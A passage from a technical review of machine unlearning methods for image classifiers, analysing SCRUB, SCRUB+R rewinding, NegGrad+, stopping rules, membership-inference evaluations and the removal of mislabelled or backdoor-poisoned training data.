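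Alternating max-steps and min-steps seems justified, since max-steps alone hurt performance on the retain set, as one would expect given the shared weights. The evidence for the final min-steps is harder to interpret. The published settings list ten max-steps and ten min-steps for ResNet on CIFAR-5, one of the combinations in these plots, and five of each for the 100 CIFAR-10 images. If the min-step count covers all the min-steps, as the published pseudocode suggests, these runs had no extra min-steps after the last round. Extra min-steps may therefore be necessary only with some combinations of learning rate and batch size.

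Kurmanji and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, trying 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 for each, 25 combinations in all. The retain error stayed low throughout, and several combinations gave the forget and test errors they wanted. They concluded that SCRUB isn't very sensitive to these constants. The results support this conclusion better for retain error than for forgetting, because "several" suggests that other combinations missed the desired result.

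The remaining settings needed more tuning. Across the twelve combinations of architecture, dataset and type of forgetting, the forget batches ranged from 8 to 512 images and the number of max-steps from two to ten. Kurmanji and colleagues list difficult and unstable tuning among SCRUB's limitations.

### NegGrad+, a simpler alternative

Kurmanji and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had made gradient ascent look worse than it needs to be, since it usually ran on the forget set alone. Their stronger version, NegGrad+, starts from the original model and combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

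$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \beta\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} l\bigl(f(x; w), y\bigr) \;-\; (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} l\bigl(f(x; w), y\bigr)$$

The constant $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between retained and forgotten images. The small experiments used 0.95 with a forget set of 25 out of 500 images, which gives each forgotten image the same weight as each retained one, but with the opposite sign. The larger experiments used 0.9999. When 100 of 40,000 images are to be forgotten, this value gives each retained image about 25 times the weight of a forgotten one. The larger experiments needed a value so close to 1 because the loss quickly "explodes" when $\beta$ is small, as it does with gradient ascent alone.

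NegGrad+ has no teacher, but its gradient ascent on the forget set should push the model in much the same direction as SCRUB's max-steps. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is $q_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. SCRUB's gradient has the teacher's probability in place of $y_k$. The original models had fitted their training data so closely that the teacher's probabilities were probably almost equal to the labels for most forgotten images.

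The more important differences are probably in how the methods treat the retain set. NegGrad+ weighs both sets in every update, whereas SCRUB makes separate passes over the retain set, including the last pass. SCRUB also trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every class, including the wrong ones, which carry more information than a label. When the two methods were used to remove 100 CIFAR-10 images from ResNet, the NegGrad+ model misclassified 4.1% of the retain set and the SCRUB model misclassified none of it.

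Kurmanji and colleagues didn't test NegGrad+ with alternating passes, or a version of SCRUB that used labels instead of a teacher on both sets, so it is unclear how much of SCRUB's advantage comes from the teacher and how much from the order of the updates. They recommended NegGrad+ as a baseline for later research because it balanced forgetting and accuracy well in several experiments.

### Running time

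Kurmanji and colleagues divided the retraining time by the time each method took. The ranges below cover both architectures, and both class and selective forgetting. A value below one means the method was slower than retraining.

| Method | Times faster than retraining, CIFAR-10 | Times faster than retraining, Lacuna-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 17.0–20.4 | 16.0–20.3 |
| SCRUB | 5.3–7.8 | 2.0–2.8 |
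| CF-k | 2.9–3.6 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Training further on the retain set | 3.0–3.8 | 1.7–2.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.3–3.4 | 1.5–2.4 |
| EU-k | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.07–0.16 | 0.07–0.16 |

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB needed 13% to 19% of the retraining time, within the limit of roughly 20% that Triantafillou and colleagues later set in their competition. On the celebrity faces it needed 36% to 51%, well over that limit. Most of its time seems to go into the retain set, which gets 624 updates against 7 for the forget set, so a smaller forget set hardly makes it faster. Bad-T is fast largely because it makes only one pass.

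These figures don't include the search for good settings. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet, SCRUB was 7.4 times as fast as retraining, so trying all 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ would take about 3.4 times as long as retraining once. SCRUB saves computation only if the developer finds suitable settings after a few attempts or can reuse them for later deletion requests.

### Replacing the KL divergence

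The KL divergence is only one way of measuring how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian (2025), in *f-SCRUB*, replaced it with other members of a family called f-divergences and analysed how the choice affects forgetting in different scenarios. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k q_k\, f\!\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right)$$

where $f$ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, with $f(1) = 0$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence that SCRUB uses. With $f(t) = -\log t$, teacher and student swap places in the formula. Another member is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both networks with the average of their predictions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

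The choice matters mainly once the student has moved far from the teacher. Take the teacher with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) again, and let the student divide its remaining probability equally between the other two classes. The table gives the size of the push on the score of the teacher's preferred class:

| Student's probability for that class | KL as in SCRUB | KL with the networks swapped | Jensen–Shannon |
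|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With SCRUB's divergence, the push keeps growing. With the other two, it rises at first and then fades as the student stops predicting the teacher's answer. Peng and colleagues regard this fading as a defect of the swapped version, because their student should imitate the teacher but receives little correction where it is most wrong. In forgetting, the fading could be useful, because the student would hardly move any further on images it already gets wrong. Each max-step would then act mostly on the images that the student still classifies as the teacher does.

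Such a brake would limit the runaway growth, but it wouldn't stop the student at the retrained model's forget error. The push is still substantial when the teacher's class drops behind the others, so the student can easily start to misclassify images that a retrained model would get right. All three divergences also have a zero gradient when the student is an exact copy of the teacher, so changing the divergence this way doesn't remove the slow start.

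Kurmanji later developed a related method with Karimian, Bagheri and others for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Like SCRUB, *f-FUM* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a problem with one quantity to minimise and another to maximise.

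## SCRUB+R: going back to the point where the error is just high enough

Nothing in SCRUB's loss stops the student once it has forgotten enough, so after a deletion request its forget error can end far above the retrained model's and make the deleted images stand out. SCRUB+R trains the student in the same way but saves copies during training, then goes back to one of them, aiming for a forget error that is "just high enough". Kurmanji and colleagues call this step rewinding. The developer has to find the right error without retraining the network, because retraining would make SCRUB unnecessary.

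### The procedure

1. Build a reference set of held-out examples with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only dogs, keep only the dogs from the validation set.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the student after every round.
3. At the end of the run, measure the final student's error on the reference set. This is the target.
4. Go back to the copy whose forget error is closest to the target.

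If $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the weights of the saved copies, SCRUB+R chooses the copy

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\; \bigl|\,\mathrm{Err}(D_f; w_t) - \mathrm{Err}(D_{\text{ref}}; w_T)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose the forget error after each of five rounds is 5%, 12%, 33%, 58% and 72%, and the final student mislabels 30% of the reference set. SCRUB+R then returns the copy from the third round, because its 33% error is closest to 30%. If the last copy were the closest, SCRUB+R would return the same network as plain SCRUB.

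Rewinding takes little computation, because measuring an error only requires running the network on a few images. But it means storing copies of the network. The largest network in the 2023 experiments had almost 138 million weights, so each copy would take up about 550 megabytes at standard precision. Rewinding also doesn't shorten training, because the target error isn't known until the run has finished.

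### Why the target should be about right

The ideal target is the retrained model's forget error. SCRUB+R replaces it in two steps:

$$\mathrm{Err}(D_f; w_{\text{retrained}}) \;\approx\; \mathrm{Err}(D_{\text{ref}}; w_{\text{retrained}}) \;\approx\; \mathrm{Err}(D_{\text{ref}}; w_T)$$

The retrained model has trained on neither the forget set nor the reference set, so if the two sets have the same distribution, its errors on them differ only by chance. Using the final student in place of the retrained model needs a further argument. Kurmanji and colleagues reason that the final student has forgotten roughly as much as it can, so whatever it still gets right on the reference set must be due to what it learned from the retain set.

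Matching the distributions is easy in CIFAR-10 because the validation set has about 1,000 images of each class. It is harder for a real deletion request. If a person asks a company to delete 100 photographs, the best reference set would be other photographs of that person, but the company may not have any, or may have to delete those as well. Photographs of other people may be easier or harder to classify, which would make the target error too low or too high.

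A small reference set also makes the target imprecise. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) uses unseen text to set similar targets for language models and bounds the sampling error. With $n$ examples, a measured proportion differs from the true one by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, this bound is 4 percentage points for 1,000 images and 27 for 25, the number of validation images per class in Kurmanji and colleagues' smallest experiments. Yao notes that extra examples don't help if they come from the wrong distribution.

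The assumption about the final student can fail in two ways. Suppose SCRUB is meant to remove a whole class but ends when the student mislabels only 60% of it. The student will probably also mislabel about 60% of the unseen images of that class, so the forget error will match the target even though the student still labels much of the class correctly. If the max-steps go too far, they can also damage the student's predictions on unseen images that resemble the deleted ones, which raises the target.

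Taking the target error from the original model would fail when the model must forget a whole class. If all dogs are removed, the right target is 100% error, but the original model labels most unseen dogs correctly. The final student's error on unseen dogs should be close to 100%.

Finally, one of the copies has to be near the target, and SCRUB's short runs leave few copies to choose from.

### The main test: 100 CIFAR-10 images

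Rewinding made the biggest difference when Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Forget error | Test error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 17.41% | 65.33% (0.47) |
| Retrained | 29.33% (2.49) | 17.38% | 54.00% (1.63) |
| SCRUB | 71.67% (0.94) | 17.01% | 78.00% (2.45) |
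| SCRUB+R | 19.33% (14.64) | 17.54% | 58.67% (1.89) |

The attack is the loss-based one described earlier, with a single threshold. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls such tests population attacks because they use the same decision rule for every example.

In an actual attack, plain SCRUB made the deleted images easier to identify than they were before any forgetting, which is the Streisand effect that Golatkar and colleagues had warned about. An attacker could do nearly as well without looking at the losses. If the student mislabels 72% of the deleted images and about 29% of unseen images of the same class, an attacker who calls every mislabelled image "forgotten" is right about 71% of the time.

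The test errors suggest that SCRUB got there without making the student that much worse on the whole class. The class makes up a tenth of the test set, so if the student's error on unseen images of that class had also risen from 29% to 72%, its test error would have risen by about four points, unless it had improved on the other classes. The test error fell slightly instead, so the target was probably not far from 29%.

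Rewinding removed most of the excess, but the runs varied widely around the average forget error of 19.33%. Forget error is measured on 100 images, so each run's value is a whole percentage. If the standard deviation divides by the number of runs, as other entries in the same table imply, the only three values that fit the reported mean and standard deviation are 8%, 10% and 40%. None is close to 29%, since two runs forgot too little and one forgot too much.

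These misses seem to account for most of the attack's remaining success. Suppose the error on unseen images is again 29%. In the run with a forget error of 8%, an attacker who calls every correctly labelled image "forgotten" is right about 92 of 100 deleted images and 29 of 100 unseen ones, or 60.5% of the time. In the 10% run, the same rule is right 59.5% of the time. In the 40% run, the opposite rule works better and is right 55.5% of the time. The average is 58.5%, almost exactly the measured figure, though the agreement may be partly luck because the real attack uses losses. A single network with the average forget error of 19.33% would give only about 55%, because misses in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, while a miss in either direction helps the attacker.

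SCRUB+R most likely missed its targets because the forget error changed too much from one round to the next. SCRUB ran for five rounds here. If the target in the 8% run was 29%, no other copy in that run can have had a forget error between 8% and 50%, because SCRUB+R would have chosen it. Saving copies in the middle of a round would help little, because the min-step would not yet have repaired the damage to performance on the retain set. Smaller max-steps would give more closely spaced copies to choose from, but they would require more rounds, each with a full pass over the retain set.

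Kurmanji and colleagues also used a version of SCRUB+R without saved copies. For a stronger attack that required very many runs, they discarded every SCRUB run whose forget error differed from the reference error by more than ten percentage points. With a target of 29%, all three rewound networks in the main test would have failed this filter. The results for the filtered version therefore come from a method that matches the reference error more closely than rewinding over five rounds does.

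### Results in the other experiments

The table shows the accuracy of the population attack in all eight combinations of dataset, type of forgetting and architecture.

| Experiment | Original | Retrained | SCRUB | SCRUB+R | NegGrad+ | EU-k | Bad-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images, ResNet | 65.3% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images, All-CNN | 68.7% | 51.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% | 73.0% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
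| CIFAR-10, whole class, ResNet | 71.1% | 49.3% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 69.6% | 54.2% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, whole class, All-CNN | 71.4% | 48.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 70.0% | 51.6% | 58.1% |
| Lacuna-10, 100 images, ResNet | 56.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Lacuna-10, 100 images, All-CNN | 59.0% | 52.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| Lacuna-10, whole class, ResNet | 56.0% | 55.0% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
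| Lacuna-10, whole class, All-CNN | 58.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 63.3% |

In every experiment, the attack's accuracy against SCRUB+R was within six points of its accuracy against the retrained model. EU-k did nearly as well, except in the selective All-CNN experiment on CIFAR-10. After CF-k or further training on the retain set, the attack's accuracy stayed within six points of its accuracy against the original model. The Lacuna-10 results are weaker evidence because the attack was right at most 59% of the time against the original model, so there was little for any method to remove.

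The main text of the 2023 paper gives different numbers for All-CNN on CIFAR-10. Its "selective" column repeats the appendix results for class forgetting, except for Bad-T, and its "class" column matches neither appendix table for this network. According to the main text, rewinding changed the outcome only in the ResNet experiment. According to the appendix, it also changed the outcome in the selective All-CNN experiment, lowering the forget error from 33.00% to 26.33%, against 26.67% for the retrained model. SCRUB alone had already reduced the attack to chance in that experiment, so the closer match made no clear difference to privacy.

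Rewinding changed nothing in the four class-forgetting experiments. The final student mislabelled nearly all images of the removed class, seen or unseen, so the target error and the forget error were both about 100% and SCRUB+R kept the last copy. In selective forgetting, most images of the class stay in the retain set, so the student still recognises unseen images of it and the target error is much lower.

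Kurmanji and colleagues extend this explanation to the size of the forget set. They made a ResNet forget 100, 150, 175 and 200 CIFAR-10 images of one class and found rewinding most useful for the smaller sets. They argue that a smaller forget set leaves more of the class in the retain set, so the student generalises better and the target falls. This effect seems too small to explain the results. The retain set still holds 3,900 of the class's 4,000 images when 100 are forgotten and 3,800 when 200 are, so the target can hardly have changed. SCRUB probably overshot further on the smaller sets, perhaps because it can change the predictions on fewer images without disturbing the rest.

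### Where rewinding did not help

With All-CNN on the celebrity faces, SCRUB's forget error was still 0.00% at the end of the run, against 0.33% for the retrained model. The attack was right 57.67% of the time, compared with 52.00% for the retrained model and 59.00% for the original. SCRUB had forgotten very little, and rewinding could not help because it can only choose among copies of the model SCRUB has already produced.

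Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose SCRUB's settings to avoid raising the retain and validation errors much, and this can end a run before the forget error is high enough. SCRUB's forget error did reach 1.67% in a separate set of runs on the same task, where the goal was to remove biases.

This run would have looked like a success by forget error alone, because errors of 0.00% and 0.33% differ by one image in 300 over the three runs. The attack found a difference because it used the losses.

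In other results too, the attack did little or no better than chance even though the forget error was far from the retrained model's. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet, EU-k had a forget error of only 13.67%, less than half the retrained model's, yet the attack was right just 53.00% of the time. But EU-k's test error was 19.77%, about two points above SCRUB+R's. On the celebrity faces with All-CNN, NegGrad+ had a forget error of 14.33%, compared with 0.33% for the retrained model, and the attack still did no better than chance. This may be because some deleted faces had lower losses than unseen ones and others had higher losses, so a single threshold could not pick out both groups.

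Very small forget sets are difficult for both the method and the test. Kurmanji and colleagues removed 10 or 20 images of one class from a large VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and repeated each experiment ten times:

| Forget set | Model | Forget error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images | Retrained | 19.0% (15.8) | 45.0% (19.0) |
| | SCRUB | 45.0% (13.6) | 56.0% (19.8) |
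| | SCRUB+R | 40.0% (13.3) | 61.0% (17.6) |
| 20 images | Retrained | 19.5% (12.0) | 49.0% (11.5) |
| | SCRUB | 29.0% (16.3) | 54.5% (18.5) |
| | SCRUB+R | 23.0% (8.7) | 49.5% (11.7) |

With 10 images, rewinding seems to have made privacy slightly worse, and with 20 slightly better. Neither five-point difference means much, because the uncertainty of each is seven or eight points if the ten runs are independent. Random guessing on 10 deleted and 10 unseen images would alone vary by about 11 points from one run to the next. The forget errors are a little more informative. With 10 images, SCRUB+R still ended at about twice the retrained model's error.

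In a class-forgetting experiment on CIFAR-100, SCRUB and SCRUB+R both had a forget error of 100% but were different networks, with retain errors of 0.78% and 0.12% respectively. Several copies had presumably reached 100%, and the rule does not specify which of them to choose. Choosing the one with the lowest retain error would be sensible.

### Later rules that take their target from unseen data

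Developers have since proposed other ways of deciding when a model has forgotten enough. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, adjust the strength of forgetting during training. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, choose among complete runs with different settings. Yao's method does both, for language models. All of them compare the forget set with unseen data, but they use different quantities and take the target from different models:

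| Rule | Quantity compared | Model that sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB+R | Error | The final student |
| Spartalis and colleagues | Accuracy | The original model |
| Alon and Dar | Average loss | Each candidate model itself |
| Yao | Share of examples below a loss limit | The original model |

Like SCRUB, LoTUS has a student and a teacher that both start as copies of the original model. On the forget set the student imitates a blurred version of the teacher's probabilities. The blurring depends on a temperature $\tau$, which Spartalis and colleagues recalculate in every pass:

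$$\tau = \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{student}, D_f) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{original}, D_u)]\bigr)$$

$D_u$ is a set of unseen images, and the experiments used $\alpha = 2$. Suppose the original model labels 71% of the unseen images correctly. The student starts at 100% accuracy on the forget set, so $\tau$ is 1.79 and the teacher's probabilities become more even. If the student overshoots and its accuracy falls to 28%, $\tau$ drops to 0.42, and the sharper probabilities pull its accuracy back up. Making the probabilities more even would not change which class has the highest score, so the method also adds random noise to the teacher's scores.

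LoTUS can therefore correct for forgetting too much or too little, whereas SCRUB+R has to accept the nearest saved copy of the model. But LoTUS takes its target from the original model, and that target is wrong when forgetting a whole class, so Spartalis and colleagues limit the rule to selective forgetting and adapt it separately for classes.

One experiment compared LoTUS and SCRUB with retraining after each method had removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. It used four measures: the accuracy of a membership inference attack and the model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. The average gap from retraining was 3.5 percentage points for LoTUS and 7.5 for SCRUB. The experiment didn't test rewinding, because it used plain SCRUB rather than SCRUB+R. SCRUB also ran with the settings from the 2023 paper, which Kurmanji and colleagues had chosen for other forget sets.

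When Spartalis and colleagues replaced the unseen photographs in the reference set with AI-generated images of the same ten classes, the average gap was 3.0 points. Synthetic images may therefore work when no suitable photographs exist, at least for everyday objects. It is unclear whether they could replace photographs of one person.

Alon and Dar tuned SCRUB and four other methods by giving each candidate model $w$ a score, where lower is better:

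$$(1-\lambda)\,\bigl|L(w; D_f) - L(w; D_{\text{ref}})\bigr| + \lambda\,\max\bigl\{0,\; \mathrm{Err}(w; D_{\text{val}}) - \mathrm{Err}(w_0; D_{\text{val}})\bigr\}$$

$L$ is the average cross-entropy loss, $D_{\text{ref}}$ contains validation images from the same classes as the forget set, $D_{\text{val}}$ is the whole validation set and $w_0$ is the original model. The first term compares the two losses within the same model. This is closer to what an attacker does, since the attacker sees only the released model. The rule also doesn't depend on a final student that has forgotten everything. But a network with random weights would get a perfect score on the first term, so the second term penalises any loss of accuracy.

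Using the loss instead of the error would have exposed the problem with the celebrity faces. But if 95 deleted images have a loss of 0.02 and five have a loss of 12, the average loss is 0.62, which could easily match the average for unseen images even though the model still remembers 95 of the 100. The search is also slow. Alon and Dar tried 100 combinations of settings for SCRUB on each ResNet. At the speed that Kurmanji and colleagues measured for the 100 CIFAR-10 images, running SCRUB 100 times would take as long as retraining about 13 times.

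Yao sets a lower and an upper loss limit for each deleted text. Training raises the text's loss when it is below the lower limit and lowers it when it is above the upper one. In an experiment with news articles, the lower limit was the median loss of comparable unseen texts under the original model, and the upper limit was their 90th percentile. Half of the unseen texts therefore fall below the lower limit, and Yao chose the saved copy of the model for which the share of deleted texts below that limit was closest to half.

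In one run, Yao chose the copy from step 40, where 57.5% of the deleted texts had losses below the lower limit, 12.5% between the limits and 30% above the upper one. By the definitions of the limits, these shares would be 50%, 40% and 10% for unseen texts. The share below the lower limit was nearly right, but the losses were much more spread out than those of unseen texts. Ten steps later, 56% were above the upper limit. In another run, the student's losses on the deleted texts never rose enough, and 93% were still below the lower limit at the end. SCRUB failed in the same way on the celebrity faces.

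The attack results from the first of these runs show why it is risky to take the target from the original model. Yao measured how often a deleted text had a lower loss than an unseen one, where 50% would mean that an attacker learns nothing. The figure fell only from 98.1% to 94.9%. Forgetting also raised the average loss on the retained articles from 0.76 to 1.67. It probably raised the loss on unseen articles too, so an attacker could still distinguish the deleted articles from them after the target was reached. SCRUB+R is less exposed to this problem because it measures the target after forgetting, although on the final student rather than the copy it returns.

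*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses a simpler rule for language models. Training stops when two averages on the forget set fall below their values on unseen text. One is the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly, and the other measures how many ten-token sequences of the original text it reproduces. The rule needs no saved copies of the model, but it checks only that the model has forgotten enough and provides no way to undo the last step if it goes too far.

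### Rules without unseen data

Some stopping rules use only the forget set, which avoids the search for matching examples. *FaLW* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such rules can work for privacy. The forget set alone doesn't show how well a retrained network would still recognise the deleted images, so it gives no proper basis for choosing when to stop.

The existing rules therefore rely on a threshold that the developer chooses. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), for example, training stops when a measure of verbatim memorisation drops below a fixed value. If the measure is still too high after a round, the method extends its changes to another layer of the network. A fixed value may be reasonable for copyrighted text, where the developer mainly wants the model to stop reproducing it, but reaching that value does not show whether an attacker could tell the deleted text from unseen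 text.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that stops when enough of the monitored tokens from the forget set are no longer clearly more probable than the alternatives. By setting the tolerance, the developer chooses how much accuracy to give up for more forgetting. The signal doesn't work with other methods. Under two established ones, it hardly moved from its initial value, so they would never have stopped.

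The stopping rule in *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) depends on how strongly the scores for the other classes respond to small changes in the deleted images. When the method removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this sensitivity and the accuracy on the retained images fell and then recovered together. Training stops once the sensitivity has passed its lowest point and exceeds a chosen fraction of its original value. This allows the accuracy on the retained images to recover, but the rule sets no target for the forget error.

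A developer can also try to prevent overshooting by limiting the size of the gradients. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) warns that this can leave sensitive information in the model.

Even a perfect stopping rule could not fix a method that changes the predictions in the wrong way. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares language models that have forgotten the same amount on average. Some were trained by gradient ascent or a related method, in both cases with additional training on the retain set. Others were moved back towards their predictions from before they learned the data. The first group ended up about twice as far from the retrained model in KL divergence, and trying 32 combinations of settings did not close the gap. SCRUB's max-step also pushes predictions away from the original ones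 without specifying where they should go, so SCRUB+R may well have the same weakness. A forget error of 29% determines how many deleted images the student gets wrong, but not which ones or how confidently. One could stop separately for each example, but Hayes and colleagues found that a simple version of this did not improve privacy.

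## Mislabelled and poisoned data: where a high forget error is wanted, 2023 to 2026

The rewinding step in SCRUB+R serves privacy. Plain SCRUB is the better choice for wrong or harmful labels, where the developer wants the forget error to be as high as possible. But a network trained on wrong labels also repeats the mistakes on new images, and a high forget error on the mislabelled data doesn't show whether it has stopped.

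### The highest forget error SCRUB can reach

For removing biases, Kurmanji and colleagues looked for the highest forget error that a method could reach without harming its other predictions. The table compares SCRUB with NegGrad+:

| Experiment | SCRUB: forget error | Retain error | Test error | NegGrad+: forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images, ResNet | 70.33% | 0.0% | 18.04% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 22.7% |
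| CIFAR-10, 100 images, All-CNN | 29.33% | 0.0% | 16.55% | 45.33% | 3.23% | 21.36% |
| CIFAR-10, whole class, ResNet | 100% | 0.51% | 15.73% | 91.26% | 1.74% | 17.84% |
| CIFAR-100, whole class, VGG16 | 100% | 0.78% | 38.27% | 49.50% | 6.86% | 43.16% |

With ResNet, SCRUB did better on all three errors. The selective All-CNN result is much weaker, because SCRUB's forget error of 29.33% is hardly above the retrained model's 25.67%. NegGrad+ reached a higher forget error there, though it added almost five points to the test error. SCRUB also forgot less than NegGrad+ on the celebrity faces, where its forget error was 4.67% against 13.0% with ResNet and 1.67% against 8.67% with All-CNN. SCRUB's cautious settings probably explain part of this.

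Whole classes are easier to forget. On CIFAR-100, where the removed class had 400 training images, SCRUB misclassified all of them. Bad-T misclassified 64% of them after one pass and 85% after ten, but it also misclassified about 8% of the retain set in both cases.

SCRUB's retain error in this experiment averages 0.78%, with a standard deviation of 2.47 points. The paper reports three runs, but three runs with that average could not vary so much. Ten runs could, if one misclassified about 8% of the retain set and the other nine almost nothing. SCRUB may therefore fail occasionally even where its average error is low.

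None of these experiments contained an actual bias. The forget sets held ordinary images with correct labels, so the forget error of 70.33% means the network no longer recognised 70 of 100 dogs. Its test error rose by only 0.7 points, so it probably still recognised most unseen dogs.

Such a narrow effect could be a failure when the goal is to remove a bias. In the earlier example of women in white coats tagged as nurses, the developer wants the network to label new photographs differently, and a high error on the old photographs doesn't show that it will.

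### Swapping the labels of two classes

The label-confusion test measures the effect on new images. Kurmanji and colleagues labelled 50 of the 100 aeroplanes in CIFAR-5 as cars and 50 of the 100 cars as aeroplanes. They trained the original model on these labels, then made it forget the 100 mislabelled images.

They counted mistakes on the test set in two ways. Let $C_{i,j}$ be the number of images of class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two swapped classes. The interclass confusion error is the share of images from these classes that the model gets wrong in any way:

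$$\text{IC-Err} = \frac{\sum_{k \neq A} C_{A,k} + \sum_{k \neq B} C_{B,k}}{|D_A| + |D_B|}$$

The second measure counts only the mix-ups between the two classes:

$$\text{Fgt-Err} = C_{A,B} + C_{B,A}$$

If the model calls an aeroplane a bird, the first measure goes up and the second doesn't. The test set has 100 images of each class, so the mix-ups are out of 200. The results for ResNet were:

| Model | Forget error | Interclass confusion error | Mix-ups between the two classes |
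|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.0% | 92.0 |
| Retrained | 90.3% | 24.0% | 18.3 |
| SCRUB | 96.0% | 19.0% | 19.7 |
| NTK | 60.3% | 37.5% | 52.0 |
| EU-k | 43.7% | 47.0% | 63.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 12.7% | 47.5% | 69.0 |

Half the labels in each class were wrong, so the labels contained no information for telling aeroplanes from cars, and the original model did hardly better than guessing, which would give about 100 mix-ups. SCRUB removed nearly all of the damage and matched retraining within the variation between runs. With All-CNN, it reduced the mix-ups from 80.7 to 18.0, compared with 11.3 for the retrained model.

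SCRUB's loss seems well suited to this task, because a max-step favours the most probable alternative to the teacher's answer. For an aeroplane that the teacher classifies as a car, that alternative is probably "aeroplane", and training on the correctly labelled aeroplanes in the retain set also moves the model towards that label.

The two confusion measures test more than the forget error does, because they use unseen images with correct labels. A network could reach a forget error of 100% by memorising 100 exceptions for the listed images, and still classify unseen aeroplanes as cars. The forget error would also be 100% if the network classified every listed aeroplane as a bird, since any answer other than the wrong label counts as forgetting.

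Something like the second failure happened when Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the test on the full CIFAR-10 with 2,000 swapped labels in each class. Three methods reached almost the same forget error with All-CNN:

| Model | Forget error | Interclass confusion error | Mix-ups, out of 2,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 30.2% | 348.7 |
| Retrained | 98.4% | 14.4% | 23.7 |
| SCRUB | 87.5% | 15.0% | 54.0 |
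| EU-k | 87.9% | 16.8% | 63.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 87.7% | 40.1% | 44.0 |

NegGrad+ had the fewest mix-ups of the three but got about 800 of the 2,000 images wrong, more than the original model. It mostly stopped confusing aeroplanes with cars by assigning about 750 of the images to other classes. Bad-T did much the same on CIFAR-5, where it reduced the mix-ups to 27 but still got 47% of the images wrong. SCRUB avoided this, although it left more than twice as many mix-ups as retraining.

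### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

In these experiments the developer knows every wrong label. A company that trains on millions of images from the web will usually find only some of the wrong labels, for example by checking a random sample. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested SCRUB and four other methods, including retraining, with forget sets that contained between 10% and 100% of the bad data. The rest of the bad data stayed in the retain set.

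They used two kinds of bad data. One was the label swap, this time between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The other was a backdoor, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The network learns to give that label whenever it sees the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. Here the trigger was a few white pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images, or 500 in CIFAR-10.

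Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen images that carried the trigger or belonged to the two swapped classes. Retraining gave the best accuracy when the developer had found all the bad data. Its accuracy after the label swap improved steadily as the developer found more of the mislabelled images, but finding even 80% of the poisoned images was not enough to remove the backdoor. A new network could still learn the trigger from the 100 poisoned images left in CIFAR-10, so retraining is no longer a suitable standard when poisoned images remain.

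SCRUB also did poorly on the backdoor, though better than further training on the retain set. On the label swap, further training did better than SCRUB. Each SCRUB run had 1,000 updates, with max-steps only among the first 200, and Goel and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ for every result. Against the backdoor, SCRUB worked well only when the developer had found most of the poisoned images, and then only with certain values of $\alpha$. In the CIFAR-10 label swap, SCRUB also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 3.3 points. This accuracy changed by less than one point in the other three experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

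Much of this weakness comes from the min-steps. If 250 of the 500 poisoned images are still in the retain set, they carry the attacker's label in the dataset, and the teacher predicts that label too. Both terms of SCRUB's retain loss then train the student to associate the trigger with that label in every min-step, including the last.

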